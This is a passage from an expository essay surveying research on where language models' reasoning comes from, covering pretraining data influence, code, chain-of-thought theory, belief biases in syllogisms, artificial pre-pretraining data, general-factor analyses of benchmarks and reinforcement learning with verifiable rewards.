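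This is good evidence for the inheritance view. A slope formula in a textbook or on a web forum is a piece of written practice, and the models had apparently learned to apply it to numbers not on the page. However, the sample covered only part of the pretraining data, so a few rare documents outside it might have mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such easy problems. Ruis and colleagues also ignored the models' later training, and the problems were far simpler than those current models solve.

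Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used models small enough to retrain, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The models trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that reversed the order. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the test problems.

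The researchers took a larger model that had just begun to solve the test problems and continued its training without one of the formats. For comparison, they also removed the same amount of data at random. These are the average results of three runs:

| Removed from training | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Separate facts | 126 |
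| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples mattered much more to the models' performance than the facts did, which fits what Ruis and colleagues found. But the test used the same layout as the worked examples, so part of the drop in performance probably came from the layout being unfamiliar. Similarly, a market trader's child may be able to price onions but not do the same sum on paper.

The study's results are also a reason to be cautious about influence scores. The scores barely predicted the effect of removing data over a whole training run, but they predicted it well over 100 training steps, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 for the larger model. Even then, the ranking of individual passages changed completely when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, although the same formats remained important. Ruis and colleagues used another method and checked it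 on a smaller scale. When they removed influential documents from a model's later training, its accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. Still, their conclusion about kinds of documents is safer than any claim about a particular page.

### Code

Computer code spells out every step, because a machine cannot fill in the gaps. If models learn reasoning from particular kinds of writing, code is an obvious candidate. Ruis and colleagues found that pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites used heavily by programmers, appeared among the most influential documents for mathematical questions about ten times as often as their share of the data would suggest. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as expected. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, and the researchers could not say what distinguishes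 helpful from harmful code.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic material, which included some code. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. The code in the arithmetic material made little difference, since removing it did no more harm than removing the same amount of data at random. Early training on code had evidently helped the model learn faster from other material.

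It is less clear what the model had learned from the code. The worked examples in the course list numbered steps with a running result, much as a program does, so the code may only have made the model familiar with that layout. The comparison also used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, which are trained on both code and ordinary text.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions to study a later stage of training, in which models learn from collections of worked solutions. It found that hard math problems and easy programming problems were especially good at improving performance in both subjects. Solutions that explored different approaches also helped, although some researchers had considered such exploration wasted effort. Models may therefore learn habits of trying and checking from examples, just as they learn formulas.

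### Why writing out the steps helps

Models often answer a hard question better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. This is puzzling because the steps give the model no new information about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute the improvement to how information is distributed across the training data.

Suppose a learner has often seen A with B, and B with C, but has never seen A with C. It has learned that B is true 90 per cent of the time when A is true. It has also learned that C is true 80 per cent of the time when B is true and 10 per cent of the time when B is false. If A affects C only through B, the learner can work out how likely C is when A is true:

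P(C given A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A learner that has never seen A and C together may guess from how common C is in general if it has to answer at once. If it first considers whether B is true, it can use what it knows about how A relates to B and how B relates to C.

This works even when the learner knows each relationship imperfectly. If its estimates are all somewhat too close to 50 per cent, it might use 0.82 in place of 0.9, 0.74 in place of 0.8, and 0.18 in place of 0.1. Going through B then gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.64. That is below the true value of 0.73, but much closer to it than a guess of 0.5 would be. Prystawski and colleagues prove a similar result for longer chains, assuming that the learner has only ever seen neighbouring links together.

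Their everyday example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article about France names the capital but may not describe its weather, while the article about Paris does. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use what it learned from the Paris article.

To test the explanation, they created networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others. They trained small language models on lists of the variables' values, but never put certain pairs in the same list. The models then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other. When each list had covered a cluster of closely connected variables, the models did much better if they filled in some other variables first, and they usually chose useful ones by themselves. Filling in irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also didn't help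 much when the lists had covered nearly everything, or when the clusters were unrelated to the real connections. The models' direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs they had seen together.

Learning from clusters was also efficient. A model trained on complete lists, including the pairs in question, needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when it answered without intermediate steps.

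Documents are like these clusters because most of them cover a few related subjects. By combining what different authors wrote, a model can reach a conclusion that none of them stated. The models learned to take useful steps from lists that contained only variable names and values from a random process, so this benefit does not depend on anyone having written arguments. Human text may matter more for choosing which steps to take. In the experiment, almost any nearby variable was a sensible next step, whereas someone trying to prove a theorem could write down a vast number of true but useless statements.

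### Believable conclusions

Text also contains people's mistakes. One of the best-known is to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. If all students are readers and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

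In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared 985 adults in the United Kingdom with several models, including GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers. Both the people and all the models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their main mistake was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People did this about 90 per cent of the time in a well-known experiment from 1983. The models also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

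Similarly, people and models did better on the four-card puzzle when the rule was realistic, such as showing a passport before travelling abroad, than when it linked arbitrary properties of cards. In an earlier study, fewer than half of the academic mathematicians tested solved the arbitrary version.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models could have copied the mistakes from human text, or people and models may both rely on their beliefs because beliefs are usually a good guide. Most situations people meet are familiar, and most of what they write is at least plausible, so a model that favours plausible statements will predict text well even if its training text contains no logical mistakes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on text with the faulty arguments removed and checking whether the habit still appears.

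Newer models have largely overcome the problem on simple syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 points for the weakest. These figures are imprecise because half of the problems used invented words such as "blargs", and the study counted conclusions about them as unbelievable. A model that rejected too many arguments about blargs would therefore seem to be swayed by belief.

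*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that the effect extends beyond syllogisms to models' use of several rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "and" and "not". Studdiford and Lupyan found that irrelevant details also affected how people and models reasoned about everyday situations. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of him. This sort of question was easier for both people and models when it was about a distant city than a nearby painting.

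Stronger models still have trouble revising their conclusions. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models respond to evidence against a conclusion. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, the models kept to their earlier beliefs, and GPT-5.1 was among those affected. GPT-5-mini identified the new evidence as weakening its conclusion 95 per cent of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20 per cent of the time. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed this bias. Prior beliefs therefore still influence how the models of 2025 and 2026 reason on some tasks, although they hardly affect the best models on the kind of problem Luria used.

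This only partly resembles the empirical bias of Luria's villagers. Many villagers declined to answer, which the tests did not allow the models to do. The villagers also had the most difficulty with premises they could not check, whereas models typically err by accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. Schooled adults make that mistake too, so they are a closer match for the models. We would expect this if models learned from text, because most of the people who wrote it had been to school.

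Another parallel is how easily the bias can shrink. One task from Lampinen and colleagues asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. The model Chinchilla at first relied heavily on the real sizes of puddles and seas, but after a few examples it answered almost perfectly. Like the adults who heard about a distant planet, it could already draw the conclusion and needed a cue that the question called for it. Examples did not remove the bias on harder problems such as syllogisms.

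Lampinen and colleagues also wondered whether models might benefit from something like formal education. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this by training existing models on symbolic exercises in three kinds of reasoning: drawing conclusions from premises, finding general rules, and finding explanations. The exercises left out facts about the world, but the models' scores on realistic problems in ordinary language rose by up to 14.6 points. This fits the idea that practice with decontextualised tasks can improve reasoning elsewhere. However, the models had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the exercises may have brought out methods they had learned from it.

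### Training on patterns that nobody wrote

Researchers have begun to test how much a network can learn from data with no human author. They use pre-pretraining, which trains a network briefly on artificial data before training it on text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data that record no human thought.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Lee, Han and colleagues used a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. To make a rule, they set the weights of a tiny neural network at random and didn't train it. The network takes the states of a cell and its eight neighbours as input and outputs the cell's next state.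 Applying it to every cell produces a new grid, and repeating this produces a sequence of grids.

The researchers discarded sequences that an ordinary file-compression program could shrink too much, because these were too repetitive. They then cut each grid into 36 squares of four cells and treated each square as a token. Four cells with ten possible states can form 10,000 patterns, so the vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, all meaningless. Every sequence followed a different rule, so to predict the next grid, a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids in the same sequence.

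After training on 164 million of these tokens, the models trained on text in the usual way. The researchers then measured their perplexity, or uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Starting with automata lowered perplexity by about 4 to 6 per cent in the main comparisons, and the models reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Models that started with automata also had 5 per cent lower perplexity than models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, about ten times as much data.

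The effect on reasoning was less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, a model that had started with automata solved 37.9 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.6 per cent for a model that had started with text as usual. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of language and reasoning tasks, the automata model scored 36.5 per cent with four attempts, compared with 25.9 per cent for the text model. On a programming test, the difference could have been due to chance.

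Automata may help because a network has to learn a rule from the start to predict them, whereas on text it can at first reduce its errors by learning which words tend to occur together. The researchers found that most of the benefit came from the network's attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens to process the current one. When they reset those layers before training on text, much of the advantage disappeared. Resetting other parts did less harm and sometimes helped.

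### Which patterns help, and when

Other kinds of artificial data also work, but each seems to teach a specific skill. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the output of simple procedures such as sorting numbers, removing duplicates and balancing brackets. Balancing brackets teaches a network to keep track of which brackets it still has to close. After this training, a network's accuracy at finding one item in a long list rose from 10 to 98 per cent. Training on the output of a simple cellular automaton was more useful for a form of addition.

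The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the artificial sequences, keeping the same symbols but destroying their order. So the artificial data did more than make the symbols familiar, unlike the practice on pattern puzzles that Yun and colleagues gave a model.

In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, adding 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of such data before ordinary pretraining made them better at predicting language, code and mathematics. The models reached the same error with 55 per cent of the usual web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that well-chosen procedural data prepared a network for multiplication better than a large collection of web text did.

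Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues looked more closely at reasoning in a September 2026 follow-up, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They had models keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves A and C. The models then trained on text and learned to answer questions that require several facts in order, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

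The stack made up about 1 per cent of the training data but raised scores on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100. Scores improved mainly on questions in which each answer leads to the next, like the question about France's capital. They did not improve consistently on questions that required comparing two separate facts. The models were no better at predicting text, so the usual measure of pretraining would not have shown the difference.

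The benefit depended on the type of data and when the model saw it. A queue removes items in the order they were added, so the same instructions would leave B and C. Models trained first on queues did worse on the questions than models that had no first phase. Mixing the stack data into the text helped much less than putting it first, and adding it after the text didn't help. Early training on abstract patterns seems to affect how a network learns from everything that follows, much as early training on code did in the arithmetic experiment.

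### Logic before language

The most ambitious of these experiments, reported in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), started with a collection of 247 patterns of valid inference. In one of the simplest, "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". A program began with a conclusion, found premises that would prove it, then found premises for those premises, and so on. It also renamed the symbols at random so that a model could not rely on particular letters. Given the premises, the conclusion and the proof so far, the model had to write the next step.

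The model trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final score averaged 87.4 per cent across 17 tasks, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained only on the text. Models that started with brackets scored 80.3 per cent, and those that started with sorting and similar procedures scored 76.8 per cent. The model that started with proofs reached 80 per cent after 36 billion fewer tokens of text.

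The tasks included changing the forms of words, manipulating strings of letters and understanding short passages. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the model could solve reasoning problems in ordinary language, so the results do not show that training in logic makes a better reasoner. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first phase had reached 80 per cent. This would exclude any task that only the text-trained model had mastered, which could exaggerate the advantage. The model was small, with 254 million parameters, and the researchers completed only one full training run for each method. The logic-trained model's perplexity was about 1 per cent lower than the text-trained model's, an improvement no greater than that from training on brackets first.

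Even a large effect on reasoning would not count against the inheritance view, because formal logic is a cultural product. Some of the 247 patterns are syllogisms in Aristotle's tradition, and others belong to the symbolic logic that mathematicians developed much later. A model trained on them learns a written practice in concentrated form. Sorting lists and balancing brackets are also human inventions, though much simpler.

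The automata are harder for the inheritance view to explain. People chose the grid size and the degree of complexity, but the rules were random, and the sequences contain no argument, classification or calculation that anyone worked out. If such data can help a network keep track of earlier information and find a hidden rule, then at least some of the mechanisms for abstract reasoning need not come from human culture.

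Artificial data is still far from replacing text. Every model that answered questions in English had also trained on text afterwards, usually on far more text than artificial data. In one comparison, training used 164 million tokens of automata followed by 9 billion tokens of web text. The small gain on GSM8K is not surprising, because a model cannot learn from automata what a percentage is, or that a shopkeeper's change is the difference between two amounts. Training on automata may prepare a network to learn methods of reasoning from text.

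The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether the advantage persists with the trillions of tokens of text used to train commercial models. Lee, Han and colleagues hope eventually to do most of the training on artificial data and add only a small, carefully chosen collection of text for meaning. In their tests, however, the benefit of automata with ten or more states per cell peaked at a moderate amount of data and then levelled off. A stronger test of the inheritance view would exclude proofs, worked sums and explanations from that small collection of text and then measure how well the network reasons.

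## From 2023: a general factor among language models

Researchers usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A table of these scores resembles a school's examination results, with models in place of pupils, so researchers can look for a general factor as Spearman did.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) tried this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Their co-author Andrew Conway had helped devise process overlap theory. The correlations averaged 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one. The researchers called these factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50).

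The name "reasoning" overstates what that factor measured. The tasks most closely tied to it tested for common misconceptions and social bias, and two tests of deduction were only weakly related to it. The analysis also used very few models, 29 for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from a public repository, many slightly altered copies of one another, and kept 591 that seemed distinct. Scores on twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models give more consistent results because models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions per test. But nine of the twelve tests came from one collection of questions on school and professional subjects,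 and none involved shapes or space. They left open whether they had found something like intelligence or only achievement.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one dominant dimension.

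| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. A set of similar tests gives a higher figure than a varied one, and the figure in the first row is low partly because that study split the variance among three factors.

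### One number for each model

New models rarely take the same tests as old ones, because developers drop a benchmark once every model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

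On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.6 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5 about 89 per cent. If the difficulty were 4, they would score about 1 and 6 per cent, so a very difficult benchmark hardly distinguishes them.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula's predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model shares a benchmark with each. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers set it at the difficulty of one old benchmark.

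The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, this equal spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions. The objection is fair, but it matters more for measuring how fast language models improve than for ranking them.

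The method also assumes that one number is enough, so it can show how well one number predicts scores but not that models have one general ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions accounted for 71 per cent of the variance on average, so other dimensions may explain some of the rest.

### What the second dimension captures

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for those other dimensions in the data behind the index. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest came from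 OpenAI.

Other studies found a different second dimension. In the base models Ruan and colleagues studied, it mostly reflected mathematics and programming. In Krakauer's data, it separated school arithmetic and programming from competition mathematics and advanced science. The first dimension is much the same across analyses, but the second seems to depend on which models and tests each analysis includes.

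Krakauer argues that general capability is breaking up into specialised skills, partly because removing the first component from five benchmarks left mostly negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. But the arithmetic almost guarantees this result. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves each model's scores as differences from its own average. Those differences must add up to zero, so if one is high the others have to be lower, and the average correlation comes out close to −0.25 whatever the models are like.

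The other evidence is that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The second group had only four models, and Krakauer says the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even with random scores the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more.

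### How unrelated skills can produce a general factor

A strong first factor can appear even if models have no general ability to reason. Suppose that translating Finnish and finding faults in programs are completely separate skills inside a network, but both improve with training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Compute accounts for four fifths of the variance in each skill. The other fifth depends on the Finnish texts in one case and on the sample programs in the other. If each skill has a variance of 1, then:

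translation = √0.8 × compute + √0.2 × Finnish texts

fault-finding = √0.8 × compute + √0.2 × sample programs

Compute is the only thing the two skills share, so their correlation is √0.8 × √0.8, or 0.8. Among models with equal compute, only the unrelated parts vary, so the correlation disappears. With eight such skills, the first component would explain 82.5 per cent of the variance, about what Ruan and colleagues found with eight benchmarks.

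The correlation also depends on which models are compared. If compute varied only half as much among them, it would contribute 0.2 to the variance of each skill instead of 0.8, and the correlation would fall to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, even though the skills still worked the same way. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to give higher figures. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, much as Spearman's older boys outranked the younger ones.

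Compute clearly has a large effect. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the first component rose by nearly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that only the first of its dimensions rose clearly with pretraining compute.

Compute may not fully explain the general factor, though. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters. These figures suggest that size accounts for only about half of what the tasks have in common, although Kearns describes the dominant factor as a proxy for size. When Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, the first component's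 share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

Neither adjustment fully removes the effect of compute, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and a company may release a large and a small model on the same day. Some of the remaining correlation could still come from compute. Some could also come from a real general ability. That ability could also account for some of the correlation that the adjustments removed, because extra compute might improve every score by improving that ability. Like Thomson's bonds and mutualism in people, the example shows only that such an ability isn't needed to explain the pattern.

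### Other things that models share

Most developers train their models on much the same text from the internet. Text that every model has learned equally well cannot create a correlation between test scores, just as giving every boy ten extra marks in French would not. Factor analysis would therefore miss an ability to reason that all models had inherited equally from human text. But the text covers many subjects, so a model that learns more from it improves at all of them.

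Training recipes are another shared cause. When a company finds a better way to filter text or adjust a network, its models may improve at everything. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch and can train for all of them. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability underlies many tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers improve many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

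Related models cause a different problem. If fifty developers each make small changes to one strong model, the table gains fifty models that are good at the same things, but they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Ilić and Gignac removed many near-copies and got similar results with larger samples, so copies alone probably did not produce their factor.

Different skills also appear to respond to different parts of training. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) links mathematics mainly to the amount of training data and common-sense reasoning mainly to model size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes eight factors and reports that fairly small models with suitable training did best on seven of them. However, its method keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to spread any general factor among them, so it was unlikely to find a dominant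 one.

### Testing the cause by experiment

Psychologists have to rely on events such as the Norwegian school reform, but a developer knows how much compute and which text went into a model, and can train another with only one of them changed. An experiment could train models with, say, ten amounts of compute on each of ten collections of text. If skills correlated across the whole set but not among models with equal compute, compute would be the cause of the correlation. If they still correlated at equal compute, researchers could give some models extra practice in one skill and see whether their other skills improved.

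No one seems to have done this on a scale that could explain the general factor. In the closest attempt, *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture of conversation, speech to children and simple articles. Both collections had the same number of words, and the models had the same designs and training procedure. In one test, the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In another, they were given descriptions of objects being moved between boxes and had to work out where the objects ended up.

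The mixture gave better results on grammar in all 20 comparisons, and the encyclopaedia did so on the boxes in 18 of 20. For the main small models trained on 10 million words, the mixture was ahead by 7.6 percentage points on grammar and the encyclopaedia by 19.6 on the boxes. With 37 million words, these gaps were 10.6 and 4.9 points. The two collections gave about equally good results on a test of basic world knowledge.

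So when the text differed and the training was otherwise similar, the two skills moved in opposite directions. If commercial developers used such different texts, their models' scores might correlate much less. The encyclopaedia's advantage may come from its long articles, which averaged over a thousand words, while the passages in the mixture averaged fewer than nine words. This would fit the idea that models learn to keep track of things from sustained written explanation. But the study compared only two collections, and the results on the boxes varied a lot between training runs. It also did not vary compute and text widely enough to show why skills usually rise together.

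### Uneven profiles in 2026

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, which means its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general score of 160. The general score is still useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show these differences.

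A single scale works much less well for comparing models with people. By late August 2026, the best model had scored about 95 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with about 81 per cent for human experts. Yet human experts still did better on abstract puzzles and simple visual physics, which are easy for most people but hard for many models. No single scale can rank both kinds of test by difficulty for both groups, because the science questions are harder for most people and the puzzles are harder for many models.

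Some of the gap may reflect how models process images rather than how well they reason. But the gap still shows why a factor found among models may not be the same as g. A person who can answer graduate-level science questions can usually solve a simple picture puzzle too, but researchers have to test a model on both.

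## From 2025: reinforcement learning and results beyond human text

Much of the improvement in models' scores on hard mathematics and science since late 2024 came after developers began training them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where and What to Reward?* that the usual check for mathematics gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, with no reward for the steps before it.

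Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Two of them end with the right answer, 5,050, so the average reward is 0.25. A widely used method called GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The two correct solutions get 1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the words of the correct solutions slightly more likely and those of the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The adjusted model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

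If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens with 85 per cent of sets of eight if the model solves the problem 2 per cent of the time, and with every set if it never solves it. RLVR therefore has to start from problems the model can already solve, if only by luck, and before any practice that ability depends on what it learned from text.

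Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* how close reinforcement learning can be to pretraining. In the version they study, the model learns to predict its own successful answers by the same rule it used to predict human text. For example, a model asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 might get the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the right answer by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on 30 per cent of the time, and the right answer by adding one number after another 10 per cent of the time. Pairing then accounts for 75 per cent of its successes and adding in sequence for 25 per cent. Training moves the model towards those proportions, which makes it more reliable but does not give it a third method.

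That leaves the matter open, because the same network answers every problem. Making pairs more likely on this problem may also make them more likely on another, where the model had never used them. Researchers disagree about how much new reasoning can arise this way.

### When the base model gets 256 attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained with RLVR. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded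 that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Unlike RLVR, training on a stronger model's written solutions did take models beyond their base models' abilities in this study.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. For 90 per cent of the problems, a base model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt. It never solves the rest, so its pass@k is 0.9 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ). A trained model always solves 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the others, so its pass@k is 0.7 for every k.

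| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 70% |
| 16 | 25% | 70% |
| 64 | 65% | 70% |
| 256 | 89% | 70% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at the 75th attempt. The trained model never solves 30 of every 100 problems, and the base model solves at least 19 of those 30 within 256 attempts, so the model lost some ability in training.

The older method REINFORCE is the clearest example of how that can happen. It in effect weights each problem by how often the model already solves it. A problem solved 90 per cent of the time counts 45 times as much as one solved 2 per cent of the time, so training may neglect the harder one.

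But the table does not show that the two models reason equally well, or that the base model reasons better. Someone has to pick the one right answer out of 256, and on a new problem there may be nobody who can. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task consists of five such problems in a row, the base model has about one chance in 300 million of completing it, while a trained model that has mastered all five will always succeed. Making existing solutions more likely can therefore enable a model to complete a task that the base model would practically never complete.

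A model may also reach a correct answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied to Yue and colleagues by counting an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, however many attempts they had. This answers part of the objection if the judge can tell good reasoning from bad.

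Yin and colleagues tested their models on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and found that the trained models outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. This is compatible with the earlier result, since the base model in the table is also still behind the trained model at 32 attempts.

Another reply was that RLVR had not been run for long enough. In *ProRL*, published in May 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it had already been strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the starting model had already been trained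 on written solutions from a much stronger model, so it was not an ordinary base model.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Because it is uncertain what a base model has read, some researchers have invented the skills they teach it. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model operations with meaningless names that act on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model learned to combine operations well enough to apply three or more in a row, which it had never practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor training on correct written solutions to the two-step problems had this effect.

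Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) (a different Yue), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was a story about a zoo or a school that took a chain of two to ten operations to solve. They then gave the models 200,000 practice samples at one of several levels of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

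For problems with up to ten operations, practice raised the score on the first attempt but never the score with 128 attempts, the same pattern Yue and colleagues reported. For longer problems, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised both scores, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The best-chosen practice raised scores by up to 42 percentage points. Practice that was much too easy or much too hard did not produce such gains.

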